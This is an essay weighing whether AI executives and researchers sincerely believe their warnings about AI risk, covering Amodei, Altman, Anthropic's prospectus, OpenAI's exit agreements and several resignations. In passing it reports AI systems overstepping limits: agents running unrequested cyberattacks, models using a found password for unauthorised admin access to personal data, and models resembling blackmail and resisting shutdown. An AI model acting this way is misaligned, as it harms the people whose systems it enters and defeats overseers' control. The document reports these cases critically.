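Altman gave his best-known warning on 16 May 2023, when he told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He asked for a government agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke the licences of companies that broke safety rules. He also said he owned no shares in OpenAI. That ruled out the most obvious motive, though his standing still depended on the company's success.

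Two weeks later, Altman and Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as did Hinton, Bengio and Russell. The statement is 22 words long and mentions no policy, company or probability. People who disagreed about nearly everything else could therefore sign it, but signing did not commit a chief executive to anything.

Amodei has written about the danger at much greater length. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay of about 20,000 words. In it he warned of dangers including AI systems that develop goals of their own, individuals who use AI to make biological or cyber weapons, and governments that use it to impose totalitarian rule. He doubted that society was ready for "almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on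 how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

In June Amodei asked for binding law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that qualified outsiders test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that failed, much as American regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

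By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. Like Bengio, he tied his change of mind to recent events that other people can examine.

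### Danger as an advertisement

The blogger Scott Alexander, who rejects claims of a corporate plot, summarised the charge that the founders' warnings are advertising in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). According to this charge, the founders call AI deadly so that customers will conclude that anything clever enough to kill everyone can do their office work. Quartz made a milder version of the charge, writing that Amodei's January essay "also reads as a positioning statement".

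Altman and Amodei both softened their warnings about job losses as their companies prepared to go public, as Ma (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. If danger sold shares, they should have emphasised it most at that point. Anthropic also toned down the danger in its share prospectus, where it mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

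Amodei's call for a slowdown is harder to classify as self-interested or costly. He published it about six weeks before the prospectus, when someone thinking only of the share price would probably have kept quiet. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion in November and its shares ended their first day of trading 17% above the offer price, though nobody knows what the price would have been without the warnings.

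The record better fits a different sales pitch, in which a company describes the technology as dangerous to present itself as the careful supplier. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, observed that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising its attention to safety, and that AI's great risk and great potential are in some ways its main selling point. This pitch works equally well if the danger is real and the company is careful, so it does not show that Amodei is wrong or insincere.

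In his June essay, Amodei rejected the idea that AI needs "better marketing", and in August he replied on X to people who blamed him for the public's gloom. Ma reports that he called the problem a "crisis of trust" and said that ordinary people had been suspicious of companies and governments for decades. He wrote that an advertisement promising that AI would cure cancer would only look deceptive, but "actually curing cancer" would work. Until then, he said, he would be honest about the risks. He thought this was right in itself and no worse for public trust than ignoring them, and possibly better.

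If Amodei believes that, he does not expect his warnings to reduce the public's trust in Anthropic. By his own account, then, he risks less by giving them than a listener might suppose, which makes them weaker evidence of his honesty. About 75% of respondents in the poll distrusted him, which suggests that any benefit has been small.

### Present harms

Meredith Whittaker and Margaret Mitchell complained that Hinton passed over harms already affecting people. In June 2026, a New Republic reporter made a similar complaint about Altman and Amodei, but argued that they have a commercial reason to talk about utopia or extinction and avoid everything in between, such as scams, automated warfare and children who never learn to think for themselves. Talk of godlike machines also flatters the founders, because it suggests that only they understand the technology well enough to say how governments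 should regulate it.

Amodei doesn't fit this charge well. If it were right, the founders would say little about harms that are already happening, but his June essay has a section on job losses, with proposals for wage insurance and for taxes to support people who cannot find work. In another section, on surveillance, he asks Congress to stop agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need legal authority to collect.

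He does, however, pay more attention to large transformations than to ordinary complaints. He wrote that AI companies should cover any rise in electricity prices that their data centres cause, but he saw public hostility to data centres as largely "a symbol or outlet" for wider economic worries. Some of that hostility may be about the data centres themselves, since people who live beside one may object to the noise.

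The founders' warnings could also unintentionally distract people from other harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in experiments with more than 10,000 participants, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. That is good evidence that readers don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. It does not settle whether extinction risk takes up limited legislative time that would otherwise be spent on scams.

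### Regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Andrew Ng had made a similar accusation against large companies two years earlier, and Hinton had replied. More than half of the computer science professors in Axios' 2023 survey also doubted that AI executives were being candid when they asked for regulation.

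Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, argued in more detail in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that Amodei's proposals would protect Anthropic in three ways. Mandatory tests would hurt developers of open models, which anyone can download. Complex rules would burden small firms that cannot afford to comply. Controls on chip exports would hold back Chinese competitors.

The rules that Amodei supports mostly do not cost small firms more than they cost Anthropic, although they should cost his competitors more if Miller is right. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, a 2025 law on disclosing safety procedures, which places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei's June proposal likewise covers only models that take more than a set amount of computing power to train, and the ten-person start-up in Miller's example would be very unlikely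 to build such a model.

Miller has a better case on open models. In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to reverse a release, which is impossible once thousands of people have downloaded a model. He also wanted developers of advanced models to protect their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a company that publishes its weights can hardly do. He did not propose a ban on open models at the time, but the rule on protecting weights would require little change at Anthropic, which keeps its weights secret, and could put an open competitor out of business. There is also a safety argument for the rule, since nobody can add safeguards to copies that strangers already hold.

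Miller's point about chips partly undermines his own charge. He says export controls led China to build up its chip industry and produced a fierce competitor. If he is right, the controls may be bad policy, but they are also a poor way for Anthropic to protect itself.

Amodei answered the capture charge in his August post by saying that Anthropic had favoured policies that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. As Ma summarises it, he accepted that AI tends to concentrate power, but said this was because models improve with the resources spent on them, which favours whoever has the most chips. He thought good rules could restrain the leading companies and still leave room for open models. He also supported a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate their own industry under government supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,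 objected to letting the AI industry police itself and pointed out that Amodei called for a slower race while his own company was winning it.

Altman's record does not suggest a steady plan to shut out competitors with strict rules. In June 2023, a month after he asked the Senate for licences, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". A company that wanted strict rules as a barrier to competitors would have welcomed both the stronger EU law and the approval requirement. But his record also casts doubt on how much he wanted the licences he had asked for. He may have wanted only rules that OpenAI found acceptable, or he may have changed his mind.

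A company that uses fear to influence regulation also has difficulty controlling the result. Senator Bernie Sanders has cited the builders' own admissions to argue for outlawing superintelligence, and a ban would be worse for Anthropic than no regulation at all. But the accusation of regulatory capture is about what the founders intended, so this may only mean that a plan failed.

Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons to oppose regulation are promoting the idea that AI safety is a corporate plot. He acknowledges that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings. If owning shares is a reason to doubt Amodei, the same reasoning applies to Sacks, a technology investor who could lose money under strict rules.

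### Building what they fear

People who dismiss the danger often say that Altman and Amodei cannot believe in it, or they would stop. People who accept the danger tend to object to the founders' conduct instead. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that it was natural to wonder whether people who sincerely expect superintelligence to threaten the world, and build it at full speed anyway, are in "some kind of death cult". Mowshowitz wrote in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Neither writer infers that the founders are lying.

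The founders answer that others would build AI anyway. Altman gave this reason before OpenAI existed, in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk that later came out in a lawsuit. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Amodei argues that refusing to build AI would give up its benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that a careful company can draw others into what he calls a race to the top. He said he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

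How much the founders' work should count against their sincerity depends on how many people who share their fear would build AI anyway. Suppose a listener starts out 80% confident that a founder believes his own warning, and that nearly anyone in his position who didn't believe it would build AI. If half of believers would build it too, learning that he does lowers the listener's confidence to about 67%. If only one believer in ten would, it falls to about 29%. These figures are invented, but the true share of believers who would build AI is probably not tiny, because many company researchers seem to combine the same fear with the same work, and most of them gain far less from publicity than a founder does.

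The reasoning is hard to check, because nobody can observe how careful or fast OpenAI and Google would have been without Anthropic. Amodei admits that the race to the top works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Buterin adds that the plan resembles what a much less scrupulous company would do. Alexander wants to keep the option of careful companies racing ahead and using their lead to make AI safe. Buterin compares this with an openly nationalistic call for America to win, and concludes that in practice both mean good people accelerating before bad people catch up.

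Every company can give the founders' reason for building, so all may keep building even if all would prefer to stop. Sincere founders should therefore want rules that bind every company, but Sacks and Miller treat those rules as evidence of regulatory capture. Some critics call Amodei self-serving if he asks for regulation, and others call him a hypocrite if he builds without asking for it. He could answer both groups only by making a sacrifice that his competitors do not make.

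### Beliefs older than the companies

Alexander argues that the corporate-plot theories are false because independent experts are just as worried as the founders, the founders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and such a plot would be very bad business.

For the first claim, he cites the AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also cites Hinton and Bengio, saying that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which is wrong about Hinton, who had only just left Google. Even so, the agreement of outsiders is evidence that the warnings are not a marketing campaign, although it doesn't make a shared mistake less likely.

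Alexander's evidence about Amodei goes back to 27 October 2013, when Amodei took part in a meeting about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. MIRI published a summary of the meeting (MIRI, 2014). Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. He had no AI company to promote, and the AI industry of the time offered little to a biophysicist who talked about superintelligence.

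Amodei attended the meeting as a critic. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky opened by saying that he and Amodei had often agreed that MIRI's strategy was bad. The meeting shows that Amodei took the subject seriously, but not that he already held his present views. His own account is more modest than Alexander's. In the November 2026 essay, he wrote that he joined the field in 2014 because of its medical promise and "quickly came to understand" that it would also bring serious risks. He did not mention the 2013 meeting, though someone inventing a history of concern would have had good reason to.

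Both men voiced concern about AI risk before they founded their companies. In 2016 Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems might misbehave by accident. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) describes him as a machine learning researcher concerned about AI risk. In a podcast interview from the same month, which Alexander quotes, Amodei worried about how to make competing organisations cooperate on safety. He worked at OpenAI at the time, four years before he co-founded Anthropic. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

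This evidence refutes the claim that the founders invented the danger to sell a product, but it doesn't rule out that they use a danger they believe in for commercial gain. Karpf and The New Republic both allow that Amodei may be sincere, and their criticisms don't depend on his lying. A sincere person can still emphasise the risks that his company handles best, or see safety benefits most easily in the rules that suit it. Alexander's dates also don't show how large the danger is.

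### Statements that cost something

Supporting regulation costs a founder little if the regulation is weak or unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, but it already published much of what they require. A government power to block its models would cost the company far more. Amodei asked for such a power within days of 1 June 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and investors are unlikely to have welcomed the idea. But The New Republic said such proposals had little chance while Donald Trump was president, and compared them with oil companies' support for a global carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to introduce. Anthropic also promised substantial money to promote its proposal, and would bear that cost even if Congress did not act.

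Amodei's September essay made one commitment that did not depend on competitors, which was to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as Anthropic's employees so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The evaluators had begun work by November. Because they could embarrass the company, the commitment is better evidence of sincerity than a call for everyone to slow down. But it only lets outsiders observe Anthropic, and Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

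Delaying a product usually costs money, though it can also bring attention. In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a senior researcher, held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, and some researchers called the delay a publicity stunt. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, but also drew attention to how powerful the model was. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. To judge how much the company gave up, outsiders would need to know what each delay cost and whether it had enough chips to serve more customers.

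A company gives up less by making promises about the future than by accepting delays, because it can revise the promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 implied that the company would pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentator's newsletter, points out that the policy always allowed Anthropic to change its commitments if competitors did not match them. Anthropic then loosened the policy in steps, each at a higher valuation. In a note to his June essay, Amodei defended flexibility, arguing that fixed lists of requirements had taken up effort without addressing the biggest risks. He may be right, but if a company weakens a promise as it becomes more expensive to keep, the promise is poor evidence of what the company would sacrifice.

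Amodei now says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. The founders have unusual power to keep that promise. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, although a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. Outside shareholders could not easily force the founders to continue. The promise would be more informative if they specified in advance what evidence would make them stop.

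Anthropic's most visible sacrifice came from refusing to let the American military use its models for any lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Trump responded in February by telling federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up business for a principle, which makes them somewhat more believable in general. Under the approach in *Williamson*, though, it supports their objection to surveillance and autonomous weapons much more than their forecast that AI might end humanity.

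### The prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence that attracted the most attention, to the effect that concerns have been raised "both within our organization" and by outsiders, and that sufficiently advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

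Anthropic worded this carefully, reporting that people had raised concerns, which was true whether or not its leaders shared them. It gave no probability, although Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

The State of AI argued before the filing that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk with little consequence, and that a prospectus would change this because the company's officers and directors must sign it. The law, however, mostly encourages them to include risks. American companies that offer shares to the public must describe the main dangers to the investment. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company, its directors and the banks selling the shares if the prospectus omits a required important fact. Disclosing a risk gives the company a defence if things go wrong. A prospectus warning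 is therefore nearly the reverse of a statement against interest in court, because the speaker can be sued for leaving it out.

Anthropic's lawyers would have had good reason to include the sentence in the prospectus even if every founder thought extinction was impossible. Employees had discussed the risk in public, so an investor could have asked why the company hadn't disclosed it to shareholders. The sentence is therefore very weak evidence of what the founders believe. It was still unusual, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in a prospectus.

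The length of Anthropic's risk section is less informative than the headlines suggested. It ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Facebook, now Meta. But the chart that Mills published also includes 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company not known as a threat to humanity. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary matters such as its huge commitments to buy computing power. Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the section included little about the risks to everyone else. The law requires this focus on investors because a prospectus is meant to inform people who might buy the shares.

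In a September essay, Amodei wrote that companies should pursue AI that improves itself "very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its competitors without it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for stricter controls on AI, accused Anthropic of warning the public about such systems while presenting them to investors as a competitive advantage. Amodei could reply that competitive pressure is why he wants rules for everyone, and in November he did propose legal limits on self-improvement. But the prospectus still shows what the company expects to do if those limits are never adopted.

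The prospectus is most useful as evidence where it describes events. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic also reported that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down. The company could face lawsuits for misdescribing these events, and the organisations whose systems the models entered can check its account against their own records.

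## Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged departing staff from voicing alarming opinions, because anyone who refused to sign a non-disparagement clause could lose vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress for the company, refused to sign in April 2024, expecting to lose most of what his family owned. He appears to have kept his shares, so his case shows that the loss a speaker expects can differ from the loss he suffers.

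### The terms

Kelsey Piper described OpenAI's exit agreement in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (17 May 2024). It barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested shares, which were often worth more than the salary they had earned.

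Five days later, Vox published the documents in a second report. One letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their shares, but in two cases OpenAI sent papers that expired after seven days. OpenAI was a private company, so staff could usually sell shares only when it arranged a sale. When one former employee hired a lawyer instead of signing, the company stopped threatening to cancel his shares and told him he would be shut out of future sales, which would have left him with shares he could not sell.

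Sam Altman apologised on 18 May, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Vox found his signature on company papers from April 2023 that gave OpenAI these powers. He may have signed without reading every clause, but OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses got there without his knowledge. His claim that the company never took shares back is easier to believe, since former employees could have contradicted it. But the threat could still have been serious, because a company does not need to carry out a threat when nearly everyone gives in.

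By 23 May OpenAI had withdrawn the terms. Quartz reported that the company had told CNBC it would drop the clause against criticising the company from its standard paperwork and release former employees from it, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. OpenAI also said it would never take vested shares, even from people who had not signed the agreement.

### What Kokotajlo stood to lose

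Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022. According to a *New York Times* report carried by the NZ Herald, he told Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety", and Altman appeared to agree, but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo explained his refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in a statement, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #8*. The paperwork and the company's messages had made clear that he would lose his vested shares after 60 days if he refused. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the shares, and he told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical.

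Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that the shares were worth about $1.7 million, while TIME put them at about $2 million. Nobody could value them exactly because they did not trade on a market. On the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo estimated that they made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If they were worth $1.7 million, the rest of the family's net worth was at most about $300,000.

Kokotajlo seems to have kept his shares. Wikipedia's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* says that he confirmed this in May 2024, and OpenAI's promise covered people in his position. He might not be able to sell them, though. Gwern wrote in *Is OpenAI OK?* that as of July 2025 OpenAI could still forbid former employees to sell. The company had told Vox only that it did not expect to treat former employees differently.

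None of this changes what his refusal showed about his sincerity, because he did not know in April that OpenAI would back down in May. Even if he had seen only a one-in-four chance that the company would carry out its threat, his expected loss would have been $425,000, more than the rest of his family's wealth.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, refused a similar bargain but, unlike Kokotajlo, lost the shares. By his account, summarised in *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI fired him that spring after he had sent its board a memo about poor security, though its official reason was mainly that he had leaked information. It offered him shares worth nearly $1 million if he signed the exit papers, and he declined. Losing them did not make him more credible than Kokotajlo, because both men had every reason to expect to lose the money when they refused.

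Many people still say Kokotajlo lost the money he risked. In a 2025 interview with him on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, the host said that refusing to sign had meant giving up millions of dollars. Alexander wrote more carefully that it could have cost him $2 million. The exaggeration does less harm than the one about Hinton because it misstates only what happened afterwards, not what Kokotajlo risked.

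### What the refusal was evidence of

Kokotajlo had not yet given a substantial public warning when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He wrote on LessWrong that he wanted to be able to criticise the company later, was not sure what he would want to say, and was a bit scared of media attention. He is therefore unlikely to have refused because he wanted publicity. His refusal is strong evidence that he distrusted OpenAI and thought he might need to say so.

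Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, which put $1.7 million at risk, is weaker evidence for his forecasts. In June 2024 he put the chance of human-level AI by 2027 at 50%, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. He could have refused to sign even if he had thought both much less likely. His forecasting record is a better guide to the accuracy of these estimates. In 2021 he published a description of how AI might develop up to 2026, and Wikipedia quotes a *New York Times* journalist who found a number of its predictions "prescient". He was also willing to revise his forecasts, and by late 2025 he had moved his median estimate for human-level AI back to the 2030s.

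If Kokotajlo expected catastrophe or enormous abundance within a few years, giving up shares would also have hurt him less than it would have hurt a colleague who expected an ordinary retirement. This makes the sacrifice less heroic but stronger evidence that he meant what he said, because someone who privately thought the danger was small would have felt the full loss.

A gain in reputation could have offset part of the cost. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that signing such an agreement should disqualify a person from leading work on AI safety, and simeon_c suggested that donors reimburse some of what Kokotajlo had lost. The suggestion of reimbursement came after his decision and cannot have motivated it. But he had worked at a safety organisation before OpenAI and could have guessed that people in that field would admire him for refusing to sign.

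### The people who kept quiet

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from the same spring, estimated that more than 500 former employees might have signed the agreement, but only five had publicly said OpenAI had released them from it. Some of the people on the post's list now worked on AI policy or tested AI models for safety, including at government institutes. Outsiders could easily have taken their silence about OpenAI as a good sign.

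Silence is weak evidence of safety when speaking is heavily penalized, as the earlier calculation showed. Here, the silence of many people is hardly stronger evidence than the silence of one, because a single contract explains it all. If 500 people had kept quiet for 500 separate reasons, their silence would suggest that few of them had much to report. The ban on mentioning the agreement made this worse, because listeners did not know they should discount the silence.

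Some former staff stayed quiet even after OpenAI released them. One commented below the post that the company's email had lifted the ban on criticism but apparently not the ban on mentioning the agreement, and so had said nothing until OpenAI gave permission. Another, who later worked at the AI testing organisation METR, had signed but could not recall ever worrying about a financial penalty. This person thought critics were deterred more by confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power to make life harder for them and their colleagues, and researchers' wish to seem neutral. If that is typical, withdrawing the exit terms removed only some of the reasons for silence.

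Praise from departing employees should be similarly discounted, because listeners will hear mostly praise when criticism costs the speaker money and praise does not. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned three days before Piper's report and wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AI. Six months earlier, as a board member, he had voted to remove Altman, though he later said he regretted it. No reported term required him to praise OpenAI, so he may have meant it.

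### Jan Leike

Jan Leike and Sutskever had led the superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike left the same day and at first announced only that he had resigned. On 17 May he added that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". Kokotajlo had made much the same complaint to his colleagues a month earlier.

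Nobody published a figure for what Leike stood to lose. He posted his criticism before OpenAI withdrew its exit terms, so he may have been risking vested shares too, but people who didn't know about that risk couldn't count it in his favor. He joined Anthropic later that month, and a complaint about OpenAI's safety record would have been welcome at a competitor that markets itself on safety. But a well-known safety researcher hardly needed to criticize his old employer to find a job.

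Leike's position mattered more than his finances because he had run the team whose work he said was losing out, so he knew firsthand what it had asked for and received. Aschenbrenner later said that OpenAI had broken its promise to give the team 20% of its computing power, which company records could confirm or refute. According to the *New York Times* report, the departures of Leike and Sutskever prompted other former employees to speak out, so a senior insider could evidently influence colleagues without a story about losing millions.

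### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies knew much more about the dangers of their systems than they had to tell anyone, and that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from filling the gap. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no financial retaliation for it
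- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- a culture in which staff may discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind. The six who signed anonymously were all four current OpenAI employees and two of the seven former ones. The only current employee of either company to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers.

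An anonymous signature is poor evidence about AI. Readers cannot tell whether the signer tests dangerous models or works in payroll, and someone who hides their name has tried to avoid the personal risk that would have shown conviction. The anonymous signatures are better evidence about OpenAI, because the letter said that staff feared retaliation and all four current OpenAI employees who signed it withheld their names. But four people are a very small part of the company's workforce.

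Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter. They risked almost nothing and had no inside knowledge of OpenAI, but readers knew who they were and could look up their work. Kokotajlo also risked less by signing the letter in June than by refusing the exit agreement in April, because by June OpenAI had promised not to take away his shares.

Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, which limited the facts he could offer. He did make one specific accusation, telling the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing with an unreleased OpenAI model in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft disputed this when the report came out. The board's records could settle the matter, but Kokotajlo's willingness to give up $1.7 million does little to settle it, because he was repeating what others had told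 him.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected to the fourth principle. He argued that it would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right, which could be dangerous. He also said that employees had always been free to talk publicly about the risk of catastrophe, with the support of company leaders, as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. Achiam had an interest in defending his employer, and Mowshowitz doubted that confidential information was the only forbidden subject. But if Achiam was even roughly right, an employee risks little by saying that AI might end the world and much more by saying that the company skipped a safety test.

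### Legal protection and what it does to a warning

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who advised the group without charge, pointed out that whistleblower laws typically protect people who report something illegal. Much of what worried the signatories was legal, because few laws covered the risks of advanced AI.

Lawmakers have since begun to extend whistleblower protections to AI workers. California's SB 53, the 2025 law that Anthropic supported, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law does not give these employees a general right to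 go to the press, which was requested in the letter as a last resort. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. His bill would cover reports of dangers to public safety as well as breaches of the law, and companies could not remove the protection by contract. The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act.

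Protection of this kind makes speaking out less risky, so it should lead to more warnings but make each one weaker evidence of sincerity. As an invented example, suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 employees are convinced the danger is serious. Without protection, 2% of them warn, as do 0.05% of their unconvinced colleagues, who may have a grudge or want attention. With protection, 20% of the convinced employees and 2% of the unconvinced ones warn.

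| | Warnings from convinced staff | Warnings from unconvinced staff | Share of warnings that are sincere | Share of silent staff who are convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without protection | 40 | 4 | 91% | 20% |
| With protection | 400 | 160 | 71% | 17% |

When employees who give warnings are protected, a listener should trust any one warning less, but hears ten times as many sincere ones and learns slightly more from silence. This loss of trust may be smaller in practice, because SB 53 requires reasonable cause and so protects an employee who is making things up less than one who has seen a worrying test result. Officials who receive a protected report can also ask for the test result, and then rely less on the employee's sincerity.

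Former OpenAI staff became more outspoken after the company dropped its terms. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve of them asked a federal court to hear their argument that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. They may have had other reasons to wait, including Elon Musk's lawsuit, which gave them a case to join. Financial pressure can also begin before an exit agreement, because an employee who leaves before any shares vest loses them even if no one makes a threat. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that this happened to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

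## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026 and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon was 27 and almost unknown when he announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. In seven posts he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". Within two days the first post had about 150 million views, many times more than the best-known earlier resignations over AI safety drew. Most of those views came before the public knew that he had also given up his Anthropic shares.

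### What Coxon said

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, so his job was to make models more capable rather than safer. He wrote that he had spent the past three years on this research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He had moved to Anthropic only in 2026. *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026) quotes a former colleague who called him a "normal researcher". He was still at school when he first came across the argument, in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that a rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence. He therefore did not get the idea from a company's marketing, and he did not come to it late, as Bengio did.

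*He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, The Bhutanese's reprint of an interview Coxon gave to TIME, reports that he left because he had concluded that AI development was speeding up and was not under control. No single breakthrough prompted his decision.

Coxon's most quoted claim was that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before 2030. He said this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who chose sensible-sounding words for the press admitted their fear in private. If the warnings were marketing, executives should sound more frightened in public than in private, but Coxon reported the opposite. His account is first-hand evidence of what colleagues told him, but not of whether they were right.

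Coxon offered less support for the charge that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had, but felt they must win the race because they trusted nobody else to. Yet he told Axios the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. This concession weakens his accusation against Anthropic, but it also makes him more believable, since someone with a grudge would probably have left it out.

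### What leaving cost him

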